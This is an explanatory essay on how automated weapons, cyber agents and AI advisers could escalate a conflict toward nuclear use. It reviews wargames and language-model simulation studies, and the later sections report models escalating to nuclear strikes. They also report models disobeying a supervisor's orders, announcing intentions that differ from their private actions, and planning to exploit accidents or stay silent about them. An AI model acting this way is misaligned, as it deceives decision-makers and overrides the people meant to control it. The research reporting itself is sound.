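States have been hacking one another for decades with very little military escalation. NotPetya, which Western governments attribute to Russia, caused billions of dollars in damage in 2017, and no state treated it as a reason for war. Schneider reviews studies of real cases, wargames and survey experiments, most of which found no link between cyber operations and more violent crises. Researchers say this is because the physical effects are usually limited and temporary, and because the public reacts less emotionally to cyberattacks than to bombs. They also say that attackers find it hard to keep their access, and that damage to shared civilian networks can hurt the attackers too.

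Bahrami, Chang and colleagues argue in *The End of the Gray Zone* (2026) that AI could remove some of these limits. They point out that cyber attacks have had military effects mainly against much weaker opponents, and that Ukraine quickly repaired the damage from Russia's attacks in 2022. They think the main obstacle has been a shortage of skilled people, and that AI agents could make temporary damage lasting by repeating attacks faster than the victim can recover. Several of the writers have a commercial interest in the subject because they work for companies that sell AI security products or build offensive cyber agents. Their argument is also mostly a forecast, since the wartime cases they describe didn't depend on AI agents.

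The record of cyber operations is good evidence that espionage and temporary disruption in peacetime rarely lead to war. It is much weaker evidence about NC3, because it includes no publicly known attack on a nuclear rival's command system while the two states were fighting. Past restraint also depended on people who could pause an operation or call it off. A state that sends an AI agent into an isolated military network may lose that ability before a crisis begins.

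## How could machines escalate a conflict that no human chose?

An armed undersea drone, an interceptor in automatic mode and an AI agent in an enemy's network can all take a hostile action that no person chose at that moment. People would almost certainly still have to make several decisions before anyone used a nuclear weapon, because no public evidence shows that any state lets a machine order a launch by itself. Even with Perimeter, in Hoffman's account, officers in a bunker take the last step. But machines could bring a government to the point of a nuclear decision in three ways. One machine could take a hostile step by itself, two automated systems could react to each other, or machines could supply so much of the information and advice that people decide in name only.

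### One machine acts by itself

A single machine's hostile act can start a war only if several things go wrong. A commander has to deploy a machine that can do harm and can't be reliably stopped. The software then has to misclassify its target, or apply its rules correctly in a situation nobody foresaw. The other government has to conclude that the act was deliberate and respond with more than a protest.

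People can intervene most easily before the machine is deployed. Commanders can keep it away from missile submarines, or let it report but not fire. Once it is under way, they can call it off only through a working communications link, which most undersea drones and some AI agents won't have. After the machine has acted, its owner can admit the mistake and the victim can wait for an explanation, as Pakistan did when a stray Indian missile landed on its territory in 2022. But an admission may come late, as it did after the Hugging Face attack.

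A single machine also has few weapons. Unless another machine answers it, the conflict can't grow any further without a human decision.

### Two systems react to each other

Machines could escalate a conflict through a reaction loop, in which each side's automated system responds to what the other side's system has just done. Network defences that disable the computers attacking them could form such a loop, as could drones set to return fire. The loop would escalate the conflict only if both governments had approved automatic responses, each system treated the other's response as a new attack, and the responses grew.

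The following example is purely illustrative. Two systems exchange responses every ten seconds, while the leaders who could order a halt need ten minutes to meet. That leaves time for 60 responses. If each response is *r* times as strong as the last, the strength of response number *n* is:

xₙ = x₀ × rⁿ

Here x₀ is the strength of the act that began the exchange. If *r* is 1.2, the final response is about 56,000 times as strong as that act. If *r* is 0.9, the final response is only about 0.2 per cent as strong, so the exchange has practically died out before the leaders meet.

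| Time between responses | Responses in ten minutes | Final strength if r = 1.2 | Final strength if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 60 | about 56,000 times the first act | 0.002 times |
| 1 minute | 10 | 6.2 times | 0.35 times |
| 5 minutes | 2 | 1.4 times | 0.81 times |

Whether an exchange between machines grows or shrinks depends on the rules they follow when responding to each other. If it grows, a faster exchange will escalate further before humans can stop it. Slowing it down gives leaders more time but doesn't reverse the growth. Speed does no additional harm if the exchange is shrinking.

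A government can't tell from its own rules alone whether an exchange will grow or shrink. If one side always answers with 1.3 times what it received and the other with 0.9 times, the exchange grows by 17 per cent with every pair of responses, or more than 100-fold in ten minutes. Measurement errors can have the same effect. If both governments tried to calm the exchange by setting their systems to answer at 0.9 times the attack they detected, but the systems overestimated every attack by a fifth, each response would be 1.08 times the actual attack. The exchange would again grow about 100-fold in ten minutes.

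The model leaves out a great deal:

- **Ammunition.** If the first act was a single missile, each response would need more than 100 missiles after less than five minutes, and most forces on the spot would run out. Cyber attacks use up no missiles, but each one needs a weakness to exploit.
- **Targets.** A weak attack that hits a warning radar or a missile submarine could matter more than a strong one on a fuel depot, and a single number can't represent that.
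- **The nuclear threshold.** The systems in the loop have no nuclear weapons to fire, so the exchange can't become nuclear just by growing.
- **Operators.** A local commander may switch the system off long before the leaders meet. After one minute, the growing exchange is only about three times as strong as at the start.

### The 2010 flash crash

A reaction loop of this kind hit American financial markets on 6 May 2010. Share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly, according to the official report by the US securities regulator (the SEC) and the futures regulator. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) examined trading in the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index.

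At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, through an automated program. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, absorbed some of the contracts and then began to sell as well. Their trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. At one point these traders exchanged 27,000 contracts in about 14 seconds, but their net holdings changed by only 200, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reported. The price fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes, and orders to buy shrank to less than 1 per cent of their level at the start of the day.

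At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contract rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes, even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, said the pause had allowed traders to enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is too short for people to deliberate, so the pause seems to have worked by interrupting the loop.

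The pause covered only one product, and some individual shares kept falling. Within 20 minutes, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from their earlier levels. Advisers to the regulators thought the pause had worked well but that five seconds might be too short after a major news event, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*.

Paul Scharre applied the comparison to war in *Foreign Policy* (2018), warning of a "flash war" on battlefields that have no circuit breakers. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* develops the idea and calls high-frequency trading programs the main drivers of the crash, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that these programs worsened the fall without causing it. If they are right, the closer military parallel is a conflict that people start and machines then intensify.

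The comparison with financial markets fails in several ways. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, but nobody has that authority over two opposing militaries, and a side that pauses alone may leave itself open to attack. Opposing forces also lack the shared information that prices give traders, because each side sees different parts of the battle and tries to deceive the other. A falling price eventually attracts buyers, but no similar mechanism returns a battle to its starting point. Exchanges were also able to cancel many of the most extreme trades afterwards, which is impossible with losses such as a sunk submarine.

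The danger in war is smaller than the comparison with trading software suggests, because ships, aircraft and submarines move far more slowly and their commanders usually have minutes or hours to respond. Cyber operations and missile defence come closest to the speed of automated trading.

### When the human choice becomes nominal

Machines can also narrow a leader's options even when the decision formally stays with a person. A drone that sinks near a missile submarine, for example, creates an incident that leaders have to respond to. AI-generated material can also mislead leaders about what has happened. *Addressing Multidomain Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Wan, 2026) describes how television and other mainstream media in India and Pakistan spread such material during the May 2025 conflict, including invented successes against strategic targets. India's military had to devote substantial resources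 to countering it. There is no sign that the material changed a nuclear decision, but it might have if a leader had believed that the enemy had hit a nuclear base.

Advice can have a similar effect. SIPRI distinguishes between software that describes a situation, software that predicts what will happen and software that recommends what to do. Prediction works well for the path of a ballistic missile, because physics determines where it will land. It works much less well for an enemy's intentions, which are usually what a leader most needs to know in a nuclear crisis. In Kimball (2026), *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the head of the Arms Control Association warns that an algorithm may give commanders under pressure a list of options that leaves out more creative, human-centred solutions. For example, a president could choose carefully from a list of four kinds of strike without considering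 telephoning the enemy's leader.

This can lead to disaster only if the software's picture is wrong or one-sided, the people around the leader lack the time or independent information to notice, and nobody adds the missing option. People have many chances to intervene, because someone reads and passes on the result at every stage. They can ask for the original data, demand another option or wait. But nothing alerts them to the need, because the software appears to be working and everyone has followed the procedure.

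A government could use exercises to test how much its officials decide for themselves. If they approve the machine's recommendation almost every time, even when the organisers have secretly reversed it, their approval adds very little control.

SIPRI expects the effect to depend on how a country controls its weapons. Russia and the United States keep missiles ready to launch within minutes and leave the decision to one leader, so a single misleading briefing could do great harm. China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives people more time to find a mistake. SIPRI also suggests that requiring several people to authorise nuclear use would help, though only if they don't all rely on the same software.

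### A crisis in which three failures coincide

In this hypothetical scenario, NATO and Russia are in a severe crisis, and both have armed drones in the Barents Sea, where Russian missile submarines patrol. No government has decided to attack the other's nuclear forces. The table shows events from the Russian side and numbers every human decision on the way to nuclear use.

| Time | Event | Human decision |
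|---|---|---|
| Days before | Both navies prepare armed drones | **1.** An American commander sends drones into the area and sets their rules for firing. **2.** A Russian commander allows the drones guarding submarines to fire without approval |
| 00:00 | The drones fire on each other, and an American drone sinks near a Russian missile submarine | None |
| 01:00 | Seabed sensors report the explosion | **3.** The fleet's commander tells Moscow either that drones have clashed or that someone has attacked a missile submarine |
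| 02:00 | Defensive software finds foreign code in a network that carries radar data, and cuts the link | **4.** Officers choose whether to restore the link, and whether to treat the code as spying or as preparation for an attack |
| 03:00 | Warning software reports a possible missile launch from the Norwegian Sea, while the radar data that could confirm it is still missing | **5.** The duty officer chooses whether to report a probable attack |
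| 03:02 | Briefing software combines the three events and rates a coordinated attack as likely | **6.** The General Staff chooses what to tell the president and which options to offer |
| 03:05 | The president receives the briefing | **7.** The president waits, contacts Washington, raises the alert level or orders a launch |
| 03:08 | If the president has ordered a launch, the order goes out | **8.** Officers and missile crews carry it out or refuse |

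All three routes appear in this scenario. One machine cuts the radar link by itself, two drones react to each other, and the briefing software presents unrelated events as a pattern. None of these systems can launch a nuclear weapon, so the war becomes nuclear only if people agree to escalate at each of the last four decisions.

People could end the danger earlier with little effort. If the officers at decision 4 restore the radar link, the duty officer can see that no missile is coming. If the fleet's commander reports a clash between drones, the later warning looks less like part of a planned attack. The president also has reason to wait, because Russia's other missile submarines and mobile launchers could still retaliate after an attack.

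This series of decisions offers less protection than the number of people suggests, because each person relies on what the previous one reported. Suppose each of the last four people has a one in ten chance of acting on a false attack report. If their judgements were independent, all four would act on it in one of every 10,000 such crises. But if the duty officer's mistake gave each of the other three an even chance of making the same mistake, all four would act on it in one of every 80.

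Three failures are unlikely to occur within three hours in peacetime. If each had a one in 50 chance of happening on a given day, independently of the others, all three would fall on the same day about once in 340 years. A crisis raises all three chances together, because navies send more drones, spies enter more networks and warning crews look harder for missiles. If each chance rose to one in five, all three would fall on the same day about once in 125 days, and the probability of this happening during a month-long crisis would be 21 per cent. These figures are invented, like those in the reaction loop, and they cover only the coincidence of the failures, not the human decisions that would still have to follow. One failure can also cause another. Wan notes that cyber operations in the war between Russia and Ukraine have affected satellite infrastructure and triggered false missile alarms.

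### Ukraine's attacks on Russian radars and bombers

Two Ukrainian operations are the closest real test of whether attacks on nuclear-related systems lead to nuclear use. On 22 May 2024, drones attacked an early-warning radar site at Armavir, east of Crimea, and satellite images later showed damage to at least one of its two radars. A second attack that month targeted a radar at Orsk, about 1,500 km from Ukrainian-controlled territory, but images showed no damage to the radar itself. Both accounts come from *Ukraine Strikes Russian Early-Warning Radars* (Liang, 2024).

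A Ukrainian intelligence source said the Russian nuclear radar stations that Ukraine targeted with drones monitored Ukrainian forces in the south. Outside analysts doubted this, especially for the Orsk station, which faces Kazakhstan. Anchorage Daily News' *US concerned about Ukraine strikes on Russian nuclear radar stations* (2024) reported that Washington had told Kyiv of its concern. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, warned of an "asymmetrical response". The world might briefly have come closer to a catastrophic nuclear accident, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Droning Russia's nuke radars is the dumbest thing Ukraine can do*.

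Russia's nuclear doctrine already allowed nuclear use after a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command system. In November 2024, Russia broadened the doctrine to cover aggression by a non-nuclear state supported by a nuclear-armed one. According to SIPRI, the new text lists drones among the air attacks that could justify nuclear use.

Seven months later, on 1 June 2025, Ukraine carried out an attack that seemed to fit this description. Its agents had hidden short-range drones in cargo trucks near Russian air bases, and operators launched them remotely over Russia's mobile phone network, according to Stanford FSI's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*. Ukraine used 117 drones in the operation, which it named Spider's Web. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Drone Swarms Are Destroying Russian Nuclear Bombers. What Happens Now?* reported that Ukrainian officials claimed to have hit 41 aircraft and destroyed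 at least 13. Wan puts the number of nuclear-capable bombers disabled at 10 to 13.

Some Russian military bloggers called for a nuclear response, but Wan found no such clamour among officials. Putin told Trump that he felt compelled to retaliate but made no explicit nuclear threat, according to National Security Journal, a commentary site. Ryabkov said that Russia's nuclear deterrent had suffered no significant damage and that others were deliberately exaggerating the attack (B92's *Russia spoke up about the Operation "Spider's Web"* (2025)). Ryabkov had an interest in playing down the loss, but his statement also gave Moscow a reason not to escalate.

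Sceptics see this as strong evidence. An Atlantic Council analysis published days after the attack calls the logic of nuclear escalation convincing but "empirically unsupported". It argues that attacks are unlikely to trigger a major nuclear exchange unless they threaten something like a large part of a state's arsenal. The sceptical case is even stronger for machines. The fatal errors by Patriot batteries in 2003 set off no chain of automated responses, and there is no public example of two military systems driving each other into a wider war. The escalation routes are plausible, but nobody has shown that any of them would lead a real government to use nuclear weapons.

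The Ukrainian attacks show that damaging a nuclear-related system doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use, even when the victim's doctrine seems to allow it. They also show that a government can absorb a serious and humiliating loss if it has time to assess the damage and enough weapons left.

Two operations that ended without nuclear use can't show that the risk was negligible. If the chance of nuclear use were the same in every such operation, these two would rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above about 78 per cent. Showing that the chance was below 1 per cent would take about 300 operations without nuclear use. Few analysts think the chance was close to 78 per cent, but they base that judgement on Russia's interests, not on the two outcomes. Acton (2024), in *The United States Should Not Further Loosen Its Prohibition...*, considered nuclear use an unlikely response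 to the radar attacks. He still thought the attacks had raised the risk, because a Russia that doubted its warning system might launch on a false alarm, or raise its alert level to deter further attacks.

The attacks also differed from the scenario above. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia didn't have to fear that a Ukrainian nuclear strike would follow. No missile warning forced Putin to decide within minutes. According to Responsible Statecraft, the war also never threatened Russia's survival. Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk* says that Moscow might have reacted differently if it had believed that the West was using Ukraine to weaken its nuclear forces. And Russia has the world's largest nuclear stockpile, so its restraint is weak evidence of what Pakistan or North Korea would do after losing a similar number of weapons.

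Wan says the drones had been trained with AI, but Ukrainian officials chose the targets and the moment of attack, so the attacks weren't autonomous escalation either. They test how a government reacts to a deliberate strike by a known enemy rather than to a machine's act that nobody can explain.

Russia's restraint could encourage riskier attacks. Open Nuclear Network's *Beyond Borders, Below Thresholds* warns that Kyiv might conclude that Russia would also tolerate strikes on missile bases or submarine facilities. Hoffmann, in *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?*, thinks Russia would see the destruction of a missile submarine in port as far more serious than the loss of bombers. Ukraine has continued to attack Russian aircraft and launchers that can have nuclear roles. In November 2026 it claimed to have struck 16 ballistic-missile launchers in the preceding months and to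 have damaged three MiG-31s at a base that hosts carriers of the Kinzhal missile, which can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead (Malawi24's *Five Russian warplanes hit in Ukraine strike* (2026)). Independent observers hadn't verified the damage to the aircraft.

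## What do wargames and experiments show about AI and escalation?

With no real case to examine, researchers use invented crises to study how machines might escalate a conflict. In some studies, people play the leaders or answer survey questions, which can show how humans react to automated weapons. In others, large language models, the programs behind chatbots, play the leaders. These simulations show what a particular program recommends in a particular crisis, which matters if officers use such programs to prepare options for a leader.

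### How people react to automated forces

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 report by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues published by RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future Asia where both sides relied heavily on autonomous forces. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve, and the systems' speed led to unintended escalation. This gives some support to the idea of a reaction loop. But no comparison group played the same crisis with slower, human-controlled forces, so the game can't show how much of the escalation the machines caused.

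In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg compared how military officers responded in a simulated crisis when a rival shot down either a drone or an aircraft with a crew. Officers who had lost a drone chose milder responses, as Trump did after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019. The result covers only the owner's reaction to losing a drone, so it doesn't show how a government would react to finding an armed drone beside its missile submarine.

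A government usually doesn't know how far a rival has automated its forces. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that varied how much players knew about the extent of a rival great power's AI use. All the players had at least ten years' experience in national security. The games addressed uncertainty about the rival's AI but did not test whether AI advice changes a player's own decisions.

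### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

A threat to start a nuclear war against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That danger would not stop a computer from launching unless someone had programmed it to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, therefore expected people to take a nuclear threat more seriously if a machine controlled the launch. They compare giving a machine that control to throwing the steering wheel out of the car in a game of chicken.

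The experiment used a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In every version, Putin threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In the automated version, he had also given control of the launch to an AI system connected to Russia's early-warning sensors. Participants then estimated the chance of a Russian nuclear strike and said whether Britain should join a NATO attack despite the threat.

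| Participants | Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO attacks | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the British public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed an attack, against 10.9% without automation |
| About 1,060 members of the British public, February 2024 | Higher with automation | No statistically significant difference |
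| 117 British members of Parliament, October 2024 | About 39% in both versions | About 9 points lower with automation |

The first survey included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence from the later versions because it could have exaggerated the effect. They also showed each member of Parliament both versions of the threat, in random order, to get more information from a small group.

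The politicians' answers only partly fit the theory. They were more willing to back down from an automated threat, although they didn't think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to explain to voters. The survey doesn't directly support either explanation. People in the first public sample also put the risk of an accidental launch about 13 points higher with automation, but the politicians' estimates didn't differ significantly.

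Even with an automated threat, more than 40 per cent of the first sample supported defying Putin. The scenario also gave Russia a large advantage, because participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have to persuade its enemy that the system was on. If NATO leaders thought there was only an even chance of that, and their belief in the threat rose in proportion to that chance, the 12-point gain would shrink to about 6.

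*Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), by the same researchers, stresses that a state could use automation to protect a conquest, whereas the Soviet Union built Perimeter for retaliation. The surveys suggest that a leader might be tempted to protect a conquest this way, but they provide no evidence that any leader plans to.

### Putting language models in charge

Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an influential early simulation in 2024. Eight fictional countries, each run by a copy of the same language model, chose from actions that ranged from trade talks to cyberattacks, invasion and nuclear strikes. Another model described the consequences. According to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026), all five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and with little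 warning. They chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but most occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions.

Fujimoto and Benz also describe simulations that Xu and colleagues ran with 12 newer models in 2025. Some models disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning didn't solve the problem.

The experiments above had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario strongly affected their answers. The models also failed to reproduce differences between people. Their choices hardly changed when the researchers described the players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. The game had no nuclear options, so it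 can't show whether models are more likely than experts to use nuclear weapons.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises between two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

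In each turn, a model went through three steps:

1. It assessed the situation, its opponent and its own judgement.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention in public and chose an action in private. The two didn't have to match.

Both sides chose at the same time from 30 actions, which Payne had ranked from complete surrender (−95) to an all-out nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities (1,000). The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers. Eight options were concessions, one returned all forces to their starting positions, and the rest ranged from diplomatic protests through conventional war to nuclear war.

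The table shows the highest level each model reached, as a share of its 14 appearances. A game against itself counts as two.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125 or above) | "Tactical use" (450 or above) | Strategic threat (850 or above) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

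*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, King's College London's announcement of the study, reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games. That figure probably needs correcting, because it counts every game that reached level 450, and two of the options above that level are threats to destroy cities rather than attacks. Payne notes three cases in which a side made such a threat in a crisis that had not crossed the nuclear threshold. The share of games with an actual nuclear strike could therefore be lower, though it would still be high.

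Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars resulted from simulated accidents, after it had chosen less extreme nuclear options. The simulation gave every nuclear-level action a 5 to 15 per cent chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. Claude never reached that level, but 14 appearances are too few to show that it never would. Even if its true rate were 19 per cent, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing no case in 14 independent attempts.

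No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model chose, a return to the starting positions, made up about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of the 268 nuclear-level actions whose effect Payne could observe.

GPT-5.2 escalated much further when games had a deadline. In games without one, it was restrained and lost every time. When games ended on a fixed turn, it won 75 per cent of them, and its median peak escalation level rose from 175 to 900. In one of its games against Gemini, GPT-5.2 had repeatedly threatened more than it did, and Gemini predicted a conventional offensive. Instead, on turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited" to military targets. The accident rule then turned them into an all-out attack.

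### The same question, asked again

Longer games make it hard to separate a model's tendencies from the course of the crisis. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested single decisions instead. International relations specialists wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, then gave each prompt five times to each of eight American and Chinese models.

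In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 recommended threatening or using nuclear force least often, in 8 per cent of answers, and Zhipu's GLM-4.7 did so most often, in 23 per cent. Almost all of these answers recommended only a threat. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

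The recommendations were also unstable. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of an escalation prompt only 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer in a headquarters could therefore ask several times and pass on whichever answer he preferred. If a model had a 20 per cent chance of recommending a nuclear option each time, asking three times would give him about an even chance of getting at least one such recommendation.

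The country in the scenario affected the models' choices more than added warnings that its survival was at stake. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some countries do threaten earlier nuclear use than others. The added warnings, which also mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option, raised the rate for three models by 4 to 8 percentage points.

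The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and scenario. Each model advised a country in the last round of a game in which the country's opponent had no nuclear weapons and a nuclear launch guaranteed victory.

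When the country was already winning without a launch, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of English runs but in none of the Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, showed no such drop and launched in most runs whatever the language.

Touchent then told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 per cent when reasoning in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese text about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims, but he could not check this without access to the training data. The results are also sensitive to small changes, since adding an instruction to reason in English raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

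### How much depends on the rules?

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these 2026 studies, so its results show how much the set-up matters.

| Study | Situation | GPT-5.2's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | One recommendation from five options, with no score | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | A long crisis with a nuclear-armed rival | Level 450 or above in 17% of appearances |
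| Payne, deadline | The same rivals, with the winner decided by a fixed turn | Level 450 or above in every appearance |
| Touchent | Last round of a game in which launching guarantees victory | Launch in 93–100% of runs |

The rows measure different things, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game but only one when answering a single question. So no single figure here measures GPT-5.2's general readiness for nuclear war.

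Payne's rules rewarded escalation. In each turn, the side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession while its opponent attacked lost territory. The outcome was mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out nuclear war in the same turn, so a side that chose it alone could win. The wording also encouraged escalation. In the scenario in which Gemini chose all-out war, the prompt said that hesitation meant annihilation and that "success requires decisive nuclear action".

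Payne answers the charge that he primed the models with Cold War assumptions. He says some historical background is useful, each model played both countries, and the models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. This is a good reply to the claim that the prompts determined everything. It is less convincing about the absence of concessions, because none of the three models made any and the scoring is an obvious reason why. When Jensen and colleagues offered "no escalation" as an option without a score, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different version from the one Payne used, chose it in 58 per cent of answers.

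A fixed menu can also leave out what a model would suggest. Jensen and colleagues reran some prompts with "none of the above" as an extra choice, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. In those answers, they mostly combined options from the menu or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The menu therefore distorted some answers but probably didn't create the general pattern.

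League and Dawson simulated a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries with AI players. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they argue that researchers don't yet know what causes it. To find out, researchers could keep the model and the crisis the same and change only the scoring. If the AI players started making concessions when doing so no longer meant losing territory, the rules would be the main explanation.

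### Fiction, stakes and missing humans

A model may also treat a simulation as a story or a game, in which nuclear war has no victims. Touchent's experiment supports this objection. Several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike, so he presented the decision as a move in a board game. He replies that researchers already test models in wargames, and that the game lets him compare the models' reasoning. But if a model refuses to discuss a nuclear strike when asked directly, its choice to launch in a game is weak evidence of what it would advise in a real crisis.

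Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist quoted in Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation* (2026), thinks the problem may be more fundamental, because models may not understand stakes as people do. If he is right, telling a model that a crisis is real wouldn't necessarily make it more cautious. Payne also says a lack of human fear may explain the high rates of nuclear use. He adds that nobody knows how restrained human leaders would be under similar pressure, since they have faced so few nuclear crises.

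A human baseline would help with both problems. None of the three 2026 studies had people play the same scenarios as the models. Jensen and colleagues say they left out expert answers because experts disagree so much that they would have needed a very wide range of them. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues had human players, but its crisis and rules were too different for a direct comparison with models.

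War on the Rocks, a national security website, published a critique arguing that games between models reveal little about a nuclear conflict that humans control. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but says models already advise human strategists. According to Axios, the US military used Claude during its January 2026 raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. The simulations are therefore most relevant to the advice that reaches a leader, though they leave out the officers who would read that advice, question it and decide whether to pass it on.

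The models are already dated. The version of Claude Sonnet 4 in Payne's games is from May 2025, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which is much more capable than GPT-5.2. Stronger models might notice more ways out of a crisis or pursue victory more effectively. The simulations by Xu and colleagues are a reason not to assume that better reasoning leads to restraint.

### Undersea drones, missile warning and cyber operations

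Few of these studies simulate the systems that work closest to nuclear forces. None of the model simulations gave the program sonar recordings, raw radar data or access to a military network. The studies support narrower conclusions, which differ from one kind of system to another.

For undersea drones, Lin-Greenberg's result doesn't show how the other government would react to what the drone did before it sank. Payne's simulated accidents are relevant because the opponent saw only the action and couldn't tell it was unintended. Accidents happened in 86 per cent of his games, and the models sometimes planned to exploit their own, for example by letting the opponent believe they were more reckless than they were. If a drone fired by mistake, an AI adviser that reasoned this way might recommend staying silent, even though a quick admission would give the other side a reason to hold back.

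The results most relevant to **missile warning** are the effects of deadlines and the instability of models' answers. A model that seems cautious in an unhurried test may give different advice when it has to answer before a missile lands. But Payne's deadlines ended the game and determined the winner, whereas a state with submarines at sea can wait before responding. His first-strike scenario also presented the intelligence about an imminent attack as credible, so it didn't test whether a model would recognise a false alarm, which is the most important skill for a warning system.

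The evidence on **cyber operations** comes mainly from Schneider and colleagues' wargame with human players. Rivera and colleagues let their models choose cyberattacks, but only by picking them from a list. If a model ignores a supervisor's order in a text simulation, that is some reason to worry about an agent inside a rival's network. Whether it would do the same there depends on its tools, instructions and controls.

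Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system as people will use it, with its own instructions, documents and tools. For missile warning, researchers could give experienced officers a simulated false alarm. Some officers would receive a model's briefing and others only the separate satellite and radar reports. The researchers would then count how many in each group reported an attack.

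## When does defence become a pre-emptive attack?

An interceptor can hit a missile only after it has been launched, and the defender may then have seconds to decide. Destroying the missile on its launcher avoids that time pressure. But a government that does this has attacked first, and it can justify the attack only with a prediction about what the other side was going to do.

### What the law allows

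Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, this rules out striking first. Many governments and lawyers think an older right to act against an imminent attack survives alongside the Charter, and they usually define it by the *Caroline* case. In December 1837 British forces from Canada crossed the Niagara River and seized and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told the British that they had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Their response also had to be proportionate.

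Pre-emption means striking first to stop an attack believed to be imminent, while prevention means striking to remove a danger that may arise later. The usual example of pre-emption is Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egypt had massed troops on the border, though historians dispute whether Egypt was about to attack. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 was prevention, since Iraq was years from having a nuclear weapon. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned the bombing.

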